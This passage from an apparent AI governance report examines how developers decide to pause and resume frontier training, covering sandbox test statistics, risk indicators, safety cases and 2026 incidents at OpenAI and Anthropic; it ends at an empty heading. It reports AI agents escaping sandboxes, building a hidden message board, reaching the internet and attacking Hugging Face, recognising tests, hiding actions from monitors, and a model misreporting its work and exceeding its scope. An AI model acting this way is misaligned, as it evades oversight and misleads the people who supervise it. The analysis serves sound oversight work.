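| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate they rule out, with 95% confidence | Time needed if each trial takes an hour and 100 run at once |
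|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% | 3 hours |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 30 hours |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 12.5 days |

Even the last row may not be reassuring. If the model attempts a million tasks during the run, and each gives it the same opportunity to escape as one trial, a failure rate of 0.01% means about 100 escapes.

A strict pass mark also fails many good safeguards. A sandbox with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would pass 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it would pass 74% of the time. A developer that wants to pass reliably therefore needs a sandbox far better than the rule requires. The drafter could instead allow one failure in a longer test of about 475 trials, which would support the same 1% limit, but must set the length beforehand. A developer that extends its test only after seeing a failure gets a second chance to pass, which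 the calculation doesn't account for.

All of this assumes independent trials. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios, each run ten times. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the developer has only 30 pieces of evidence, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%. Statisticians often approximate less extreme cases with the formula

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

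where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between them. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.2, 300 trials are worth about 107, and the limit is 2.8%. Thirty thousand slight variations on one attack might prove less than a few hundred different ones.

The trials must also resemble what the model will face. In July 2026 OpenAI described testing a new monitoring system before restoring limited internal access to its long-horizon model. Staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is good evidence that a fix works on known failures, but nobody can use it to estimate the failure rate in new situations, because staff chose the cases for the misbehavior in them.

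The evidence is weaker still if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model escapes in 2% of the trials that it doesn't recognise as tests, and behaves well in the rest. If it recognised none of the 300 trials, it would pass only 0.2% of the time. If it recognised 80% of them, only the other 60 could reveal an escape, and it would pass 30% of the time. If it recognised every trial, it would always pass, no matter how many the developer ran.

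OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set specific blocking thresholds, according to The Indian Express. This is a useful addition to any list of pass marks, but the measurement depends on the model revealing that it has recognised a test. OpenAI explains that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat than when it leaves this out. The same is true when a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested.

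Finally, the result applies only to the checkpoint that staff tested. If a rare escape earns a high score, further reinforcement learning can make escapes common. A clean result therefore needs an expiry date, as a capability milestone does.

### Paired indicators

A fixed list applies the same pass marks whether the model has just reached the alarm level or is far above it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) instead calls for stronger safeguards as the model becomes more capable, a method borrowed from established risk management.

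Like the risk thresholds of Koessler and colleagues, the method starts from an acceptable level of risk (the *risk tolerance*) and a model of how harm could occur. From these, analysts derive a *key risk indicator*, such as a score on a set of tasks, and a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a stated level, the control indicator must reach a matching one. If the developer can't achieve this, it must pause development until it can.

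Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, must be protected at the third of RAND's security levels. This requirement is meant to keep the yearly risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Fixing any two of the three quantities (risk tolerance, capability and safeguards) determines the third. This keeps the definition of "acceptable" from being circular, because someone must state the acceptable risk before deriving the safeguards from it.

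For the invented run, suppose the tolerance is a 1% yearly chance that the model escapes and causes serious damage. Analysts expect 100 escape attempts a year. For damage to follow, an attempt must get past both the sandbox and the monitor, and a more capable model is more likely to do damage once it is out. The limit on the combined failure rate is:

tolerance ÷ (attempts per year × chance that an undetected escape causes damage)

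| Score on the cyberattack tasks | Chance that an undetected escape causes damage | Highest combined failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 1 in 500 |
| 60% | 20% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 80% | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |

The checkpoint scored 62%, so the 60% row applies. The clean trials put the sandbox's failure rate at no more than 1%, and the monitor missed 6% of violations. Multiplying the two gives 0.06%, or about one in 1,670, which is slightly worse than the limit. The developer could improve the monitor to catch 95% of violations, as under the fixed list, or run another 60 trials on the sandbox. If all 60 were clean, the upper limit on the sandbox's failure rate would fall to 0.83% and the combined rate to 0.05%. More testing can therefore end the pause without any change to the safeguards, because part of the estimated risk came from uncertainty about the sandbox's failure rate.

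The developer can also work out the next requirement in advance. At a score of 80%, with a monitor that catches 95%, it would need to show a sandbox failure rate of 0.4% or less, which would take 750 clean trials. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to compromise. Developers can use trends from earlier models to predict which levels a run will reach, and prepare the safeguards. During training, they would then mainly need to take measurements and run open-ended attacks on the system. Those attacks might well uncover the shared software store, and the developer would then have to revise its risk model and perhaps its indicators.

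But this precision can mislead, because multiplying the two rates assumes that the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. If half of the tricks that opened the sandbox also hid the model's actions from the monitor, the combined rate would be 0.5%, ten times the limit. The 100 attempts and the chances of damage are also guesses. Campos and colleagues suggest basing such guesses on structured surveys of experts. For instance, experts might identify which task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede that it is still hard to quantify the link between capabilities and risk.

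Campos and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of safeguard, and the numbers work best for two of them. Developers can measure containment, or at least assign it a security level, and count how often users get around restrictions. Once a model passes a certain level of ability, though, its developer also needs evidence that it won't cause the harm it is able to cause. Campos and colleagues call the methods for producing this evidence assurance processes, and wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated one with strong guarantees for large language models. One conceivable indicator is the percentage of a network's components that researchers can explain accurately, but nobody knows what percentage would be enough.

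### Safety cases

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, and the developer chooses how to support that claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an influential early paper, puts the burden on developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and fields including aviation, carmaking and healthcare have since adopted them.

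Before making a safety argument, the developer has to decide what the system includes. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the parts of the world they are responsible for. If the boundary is too tight, nobody is responsible for some risks, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to answer for things they can't control. The engineers also state the conditions under which their argument holds. The July attack on Hugging Face shows why this matters. OpenAI had deliberately left its new deployment safeguards off for the evaluation involved, so evidence that they worked in internal use did not apply to it.

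For the invented run, the developer might claim that two more weeks of training are very unlikely to cause serious damage outside its own systems. It breaks the claim into three parts: the sandbox will hold; if it doesn't, the monitor will detect the failure and staff will stop the run in time; and the training tasks don't reward attempts to escape. The developer presents evidence for each part and explains why the evidence supports it. The 300 clean trials, for example, are relevant only if they resemble what the model will do in the next two weeks.

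A reviewer then looks for weak points, asks whether the trials covered every service the model can reach, and discovers the shared store. The developer closes that route and repeats the trials. The reviewer also reads the 12 violations that the monitor missed. If they are all minor, such as opening a file without permission, the reviewer may accept 94%. If one is an attempt to send data out of the company, even 99% might not be enough. The other two designs didn't require anyone to read those violations, and the safety case didn't guarantee that anyone would. A less thorough reviewer might have approved the run without reading them or asking about the store.

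A reviewer can test separate claims more easily than a general assurance of safety. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, is examining four such claims, including one about whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI has adopted parts of all three designs. Its September guidelines describe what a safety case for frontier reinforcement learning should contain, in sections on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

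Some items are meant to stop training from producing bad behaviour. Developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, and adjust graders to penalise it. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, since a model rewarded or penalised for its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from the monitor. Other items protect the evidence. OpenAI recommends storing records of what models do where nobody can alter them. A developer should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects, as 卜 reports. Senior managers are responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in their performance reviews.

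These guidelines, the stage reviews in OpenAI's November account, and the company's August measures settle much, but they leave the decisive questions to human judgment.

| Subject | Fixed in advance | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | No live internet access during frontier training; repeated attacks on the company's own sandboxes | Whether the containment is strong enough for this model |
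| Monitoring | Required for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | How many violations a monitor may miss |
| Recognition of tests | Developers measure it and set a blocking threshold | Where to put the threshold |
| Alignment | Evaluation during training | How much evidence is enough |
| Approval | Several senior reviewers, each with a veto | What would justify a veto |
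| Next stage | A safety review | Whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access |

OpenAI also says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations in the last row, so the document doesn't guarantee that the group will see each one.

OpenAI has been more exact about security than about alignment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the July attack, staff decided for each piece of paused research whether it could safely resume. Many projects involving Astra had to wait until staff had moved them to more strongly isolated systems, which an engineer can check. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but did not say how much more. It was probably less exact about alignment because researchers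 don't know how to measure it as well as they can measure security.

Better evidence is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, and says that the new security standards were very expensive and caused major delays. Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise go to research, which gives a developer a reason to prefer a lower pass mark for it.

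OpenAI requires an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, and since the September pause it has made this requirement harder to overlook. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. The software that runs the model needs the system's permission before producing output, and if the system fails, everything it covers stops. OpenAI has fixed this default for technical failures but hasn't fixed how good a justification must be to win approval.

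OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unprecedented complexity. It expects the guidelines to change and is working on a framework to codify them. Mowshowitz thinks that adopting all the guidelines would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice, but still wouldn't make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This would matter when setting conditions for resuming training, because a record showing no successful escapes could otherwise leave out hundreds of attempts.

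### Critics of safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by safety engineers at the University of York, objects that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the method. Safety engineers start a safety case when development begins and revise it until they retire the system. Most work on AI safety cases, according to the paper, focuses on the decision to deploy and treats a finished model as safe because testers found nothing wrong. The paper says developers should instead show how their decisions throughout development made the model safe.

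They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers reduced the chance of harm at every step, not because test planes didn't crash. The arithmetic supports them. To show by testing alone that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flight, so engineers have to argue from the design. AI developers have less to argue from, because nobody designs a model's behaviour the way engineers design a wing, but developers do design the sandbox, the training tasks and the monitoring.

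Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published outline uses only test evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, and does not explain why that evidence establishes the claim. Other work uses separate cases for different stages of development, such as pretraining, although a decision at one stage can create a danger at another. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that developers write only to confirm what they have already decided.

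The advocates had anticipated part of this criticism. *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines development to include design, training, fine-tuning and the addition of safeguards, though it was written mainly with deployment in mind. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this paper briefly discusses the whole life of a system, and that Clymer and colleagues, in another early proposal, said their method could be adapted to decisions about continuing training. They also credit the existing work with rigorous testing and want to improve the approach. The two sides agree on the principle, but the published examples still cover training in much less detail than deployment. OpenAI's guidelines partly close that gap because they concern training itself, but they cover only reinforcement learning and so repeat the division into stages that the York critics dislike.

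Clymer and colleagues suggested turning safety arguments into hard standards over time, much as Schuett and colleagues would move from principles to rules. Feakins and colleagues disagree, arguing that a safety case should stay flexible and specific to its context. Both can be right about different parts of a rule. A rule can set a fixed ban on internet access during training and still require the developer to argue, for each model, that the ban and its other safeguards are enough.

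Long, a doctoral student in York's safety community, doubts that better engineering practice will solve the problem. He argues that anyone who applies the community's methods to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific questions in agent foundations, a field that studies what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. In his view, it isn't clear how to use the established methods on advanced AI, or whether they work for it.

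Alek Westover works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) opposes a scheme in which outside auditors can halt development if a company's case for deploying a model doesn't convince them. He argues that such a scheme may act too late because it waits until danger is imminent. It also doesn't protect research ideas that thieves could steal and misuse even if the company never built a dangerous model. Requiring a case before each training run would move the check earlier, but it still wouldn't protect those ideas.

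Westover's other main objection, which applies to training as much as to deployment, is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to let work continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Campos and colleagues' admission about assurance processes supports his premise, but his conclusion depends on what happens when a case fails to convince reviewers.

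The three designs differ in what happens by default when the evidence falls short. A developer that can't meet a fixed pass mark or a required control indicator can't resume training unless someone changes the rule. Under a safety case, a reviewer has to reject the developer's case, perhaps several times, while an expensive training run stands idle. Drafters can remove some of that pressure by writing the default into the rule, so that training waits until the reviewers accept the case and a developer that fails any fixed minimum test cannot submit one. For the most capable models, that could mean waiting for methods that don't yet exist.

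## How companies decided to pause and resume training in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, delayed or withdrew frontier models at least seven times. Each time, the company followed some rules it had already written and decided the rest as it went. Almost all the detail comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose, so there may be no public account of times when staff overruled a warning or paused a run for a weekend.

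### The long-horizon model

The model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use and later restored could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI reported in July that staff had told it to post the results of one test only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the test's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. Staff quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

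OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of persistence, so the company based its decision to withdraw the model on what staff saw while monitoring its use. It restored the model mainly because of the replay test, in which the new monitor missed only actions that OpenAI judged low-severity. One of these was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, which did no damage because it timed out. In another case, the model tried to enter other employees' computing environments without a good reason.

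A reviewer who graded actions by the harm they could have caused might have rated that command as serious. A sensible severity scale written before the test would have settled the question. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so a replay without alerts may only mean that the monitor had nothing to catch. The company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

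### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July break-in to May, when the company was training research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work separately. On 12 May one of them left a note for others in an internal service that supplies software to the sandboxes, and agents gradually turned the service into a message board. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the service when it failed in July did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant.

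The service failed on 4 July because agents were using it heavily. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July agents had created a new board and regained internet access. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI should not have restarted the evaluations just because the service worked again, since staff had not understood what the agents were doing with it. If the company had required staff to explain the outage before restarting, someone might have connected it with the warnings from May. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, and staff connected the two events the next day.

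The evaluation asked agents to exploit flaws in software, and some of its tasks may have no known solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some looked for the answers on other companies' systems. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising an impossible task and stopping.

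#### Would a milestone have helped?

The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated Sol's cyber abilities High, one level below Critical, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If the main model belonged at the same level, the duty to halt development at Critical would not have applied. OpenAI may have underestimated the model, as Pachocki believes. But the agents also pooled their discoveries and computing power, which by OpenAI's account made them far more capable together than any one alone. Testing a milestone with a single agent would miss that gain.

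The agents' behaviour gave an earlier warning. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that agents had probed the limits of their environment more often as training went on, and that serious unauthorised communication had also increased. A rule could require a pause whenever either rate exceeds a set limit at a checkpoint. That limit would be fixed, like a capability milestone, but it would apply to what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

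OpenAI calculated these rates only after the attack, using monitoring it had improved with hindsight, so the trend might have been less clear in June. The same caution applies to its finding that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk to include severe harm from developing a model, so there was a principle covering such incidents, but recognising an incident in time was harder.

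#### The two-week pause

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also quarantined the weights of the research model behind the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment", which did not include the research model. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for gaps, and extended monitoring to previously unmonitored work.

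OpenAI's August account describes these improvements in some detail but doesn't report a test result that led the company to end the pause. Staff may have set a standard and needed two weeks to meet it, or they may have decided on two weeks and improved what they could in that time. An outsider can't tell which, and only the first would be a resumption condition as defined in the previous section.

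OpenAI also gave varying explanations for the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) puts the start of the pause in July, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The incident is therefore the more likely cause, even if OpenAI had planned some of the safeguards earlier.

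### Astra and the largest training run

OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. It based the finding on a few days of test results and on expert assessments. Axios suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI acted before it had established that Astra was at that level, but it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue under closer monitoring. Separately, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and gave both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down.

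Confirming the finding took until 1 September. OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into the training data, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Experts also had Astra look for flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown ones and combined them into working attacks. The experts' evidence is much closer to what the written threshold describes than either test is, but it took longer to produce than the first results.

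OpenAI had restarted the largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. In the same announcement, it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. If the framework's duty to halt had been the only reason to pause, it would have taken effect after the risky period, when OpenAI already considered its safeguards adequate. The milestone was useful in August because of its weaker trigger, "cannot rule out".

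The reason for holding the run also changed. In August OpenAI was waiting for more evidence of alignment. In September it attributed the restart to new safety and security requirements for the training environment, and mentioned stronger alignment thresholds without giving them. It did report alignment results for Astra. In a test based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI had designed that test around a failure it already knew about, and the run it was holding was meant to produce later versions of Astra, which might behave differently.

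A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause after the July attack had delayed Astra's release by some weeks, and that further safety work then took extra time. After 28 August, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### The September pause

The next pause began after a model found a way to question a public chatbot during a training task. Singh, writing for Reuters, dates the pause to 2 September, but OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), dates it to 20 September. The later date fits OpenAI's statement that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

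The 11 days seem to start when OpenAI stopped the affected run. It decided only later to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, on Friday 25 September according to Condon. If that date is right, the wider pause lasted about six days. Condon also links the decision to OpenAI's disclosure a few hours earlier that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. The incident report names only the chatbot episode as the cause, though the disclosure may have added to the pressure.

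OpenAI's safety case for this run rested on two assumptions: the model could not reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false, which gave the company a precise reason to stop even though the model had not crossed any capability threshold. A general rule could let developers choose the assumptions in each model's safety case but require them to stop training whenever one fails.

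The response was less orderly because OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute limit introduced in August applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. Setting such a limit in advance is of little use if the people on duty don't know that it applies.

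#### What allowed training to resume

OpenAI published two conditions for resuming training while the pause was still in force. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming, or deliberate attacks on its own systems. It was less specific in its statement to the press, where it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The published conditions are better because an outsider can ask whether OpenAI met them. But the second requires only that the red-teaming take place, so OpenAI could meet it regardless of the results.

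After the July attack, OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Its red-teaming agents discovered weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training. It reported that the attacks had revealed no easy way for agents to get online that they could have hidden from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. A stricter condition for resuming would have required a second round of attacks after the repairs and stated a maximum number of successful escapes.

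Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

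OpenAI resumed training under a stricter rule that bans live internet access during frontier training. The ban is simple to state and much easier to check than a general claim that the sandbox is secure. It will last until the company judges its safeguards adequate, so lifting it depends on the same kind of judgement as before.

The company abandoned the model that had contacted the chatbot and never resumed its training, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. This was its strictest decision that year. If a developer had only closed the gap and continued training, it would have kept a model that had already learned to look for such gaps.

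### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also worse at staying within its authorised scope, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said this was not one of the models involved in the September pause.

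The High and Critical levels describe what a model can do, so neither would have caught this problem. A model can become less honest without becoming more capable. OpenAI found the regression by testing GPT-6.1's behaviour and comparing the results with those of GPT-6 Astra. This method is practical because nobody has to agree on how much deception is acceptable in absolute terms, but its standard depends on the previous model. If GPT-6 Astra had been more deceptive, the same results for GPT-6.1 might have looked like progress.

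Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. Commercial and safety reasons both supported the decision, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was deceptive but very popular. The company hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later versions of GPT-6, so it discarded the results of one round of reinforcement learning and kept the expensive pretraining.

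### Anthropic's pauses and delays

After OpenAI announced its summer pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, Axios reported on 19 August in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. Its assurance therefore did not reliably indicate whether it would need to pause.

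In November, Anthropic announced two calendar-based limits, one of which delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. That count is evidence of hard work, but it doesn't show how many issues remain or how serious they are. No one outside the company knows what progress would satisfy it when it reviews the delay in January.

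Amodei considers a six-week delay a substantial sacrifice because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* explains.

The other limit is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new advanced model to help build its successors. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

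People and older models can presumably keep working on the successor during the wait, so the project loses only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. If the new model makes the work s times as fast, and the project is long enough to outlast the wait, then:

delay to the successor = length of the wait × (1 − 1/s)

| How much the new model speeds up the work | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
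|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 81 days |

The wait therefore causes little delay when a new model would contribute little and more when it would contribute a lot, without anyone having to measure its abilities. The model can't shorten the wait by underperforming in a test, and no benchmark has to stay valid. But the wait can delay a successor by at most 14 days, however dangerous the model is, and the model may then start work whatever the company has learned about it. A drafter who adopted such a rule would also have to define when the 14 days begin. If they begin when the model is finished, a developer could put a late checkpoint to work before then.

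### What set off each decision

The table leaves out Anthropic's summer pause.

| Decision | Fixed beforehand | Judged at the time | What ended it | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws its long-horizon model | Limited access, with monitoring | Whether the failures justified withdrawal; how serious the missed actions were | A replay of known failures with new safeguards | Examples and a summary, after restoring access |
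| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | An incident response plan | Which work to stop, and for how long | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | A detailed incident report, but no pass mark for restarting |
| OpenAI slows Astra and holds its largest run | The Critical threshold, in words | Whether "cannot rule out" was enough; which work to pause | New requirements for the training environment | The requirements in outline and some test results |
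| OpenAI pauses its most capable models in September | Two assumptions in a safety case | Whether to extend the pause to other models; whether to abandon one | Repairs after red-teaming, and a ban on internet access | Conditions during the pause; findings after the restart |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of alignment | Whether the model was too much worse than its predecessor | Nothing: OpenAI cancelled the release | The two areas in which it had become worse |
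| Anthropic delays pretraining | A policy that allows voluntary pauses | The length of the delay | A review in January, if Anthropic is satisfied | Its reasons and the number of security issues fixed |
| Anthropic waits before using new models to build others | A wait of 14 days | Which models count as new and advanced | The date | The length, and the possibility of a longer wait |

A capability milestone was clearly the trigger in only one case, the slowdown of Astra, and was one of two reasons for holding the largest run. In the other cases at OpenAI, staff reacted to an incident, behaviour they had seen in use, or an alignment test. A rule based only on capability milestones would have missed most of the events that led OpenAI to stop work in 2026.

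Milestones are still useful. In August, the Critical threshold led OpenAI to restrict a dangerous ability before Astra had caused any known harm, whereas the two-week pause came after agents had broken into another company. The two kinds of trigger cover different dangers, and the evidence from 2026 supports using both.

The evidence is thin, though. Five of the seven rows concern one company. Google, Meta and xAI don't appear, perhaps because they had fewer problems, looked for them less carefully or disclosed less. It is also unclear what would have happened without the pauses. OpenAI paused its largest run for several weeks and then restarted it. If nothing goes wrong in that run, it could be because the new safeguards prevented an accident or because none would have happened anyway. OpenAI has a similar problem in judging how much it gave up by pausing. According to Infocom, a Greek technology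 site, the company said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made the decision without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

Outsiders also learned of OpenAI's restarts late. The company announced the two-week pause and its end at the same time. It disclosed the 28 August restart four days later and the 1 October restart 22 days later. In each case, the public could question the evidence only after training had resumed.

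## Checking a developer's decisions from outside

When OpenAI restarted training in 2026, outsiders had little beyond the company's own account of why restarting was safe. A reviewer with access to the evidence could check such a decision properly. How much access the reviewer needs depends on whether the developer applied a fixed milestone or used its judgement.

### What a reviewer needs

To check a fixed milestone, the reviewer needs the test, the score and a record of how staff obtained it. The record should identify the checkpoint, the number of attempts, the tools and time allowed, and any tasks that staff excluded from the score. With this information and access to the checkpoint, the reviewer can rerun the test without knowing the developer's reasoning.

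Outside evaluators can test a model without showing the developer the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on one such scheme, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

To check a flexible assessment, a reviewer needs the developer's reasoning, the evidence the developer left out, and access to the people who decided. The written reasoning is not enough, because a developer can make a weak case look strong by omitting one bad result. Those people can explain which alternatives they considered, who objected, and whether they wrote the argument before or after deciding. Documents such as the written dissents that OpenAI's September guidelines require would also help, if the reviewer can read them.

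Under either approach, the reviewer has to examine the system the company will use. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this.

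### One disputed result, two reviews

Suppose a developer gives a checkpoint 200 cyberattack tasks, with three attempts at each. It reports that the model solved 94 of them, or 47%, and continues training. A reviewer then discovers that the testing software crashed on 20 tasks, which staff counted as failures. When the reviewer reruns them, the model solves eight, which raises the score to 102, or 51%. The developer's report also omits an engineer's informal trial, in which the model had better tools and solved 126 tasks, or 63%.

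The fixed rule requires the developer to pause training if the model solves 100 or more tasks with the standard tools. Under the flexible rule, the developer has argued that training can safely continue because the model's score is modest and the sandbox is strong.

| Possible error | Review under the fixed pass mark | Review of the reasoned judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff counted crashed tasks as failures | The corrected score obliges the developer to pause | The developer can reply that four percentage points change nothing |
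| The developer left out the trial with better tools | No breach, because the rule counts only the standard tools | A serious gap in the argument, if the reviewer learns of the trial |
| A pass mark of 50% is too high to be safe | The reviewer can criticise the rule, but the developer has followed it | The reviewer can challenge the developer's reasons for treating the score as modest |
| The developer relaxed its standard after seeing the result | Easy to detect if the developer had published the rule | Hard to detect without records of earlier decisions |

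Under the fixed rule, a small error decides the outcome, but the developer can ignore the most worrying result. The reasoned judgement gives the reviewer grounds to ask about that result, but the reviewer may never hear of it without talking to the engineer. Even then, the developer could argue that its sandbox would contain a model that scores 63%. The reviewer might be unconvinced but couldn't prove that the developer had broken a rule.

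A drafter could keep the pass mark and also require the developer to show the reviewer every result on these tasks, whatever tools its staff used. Hiding the informal trial would then be a breach even if people disagreed about how much the trial mattered.

### What the published frameworks let outsiders check

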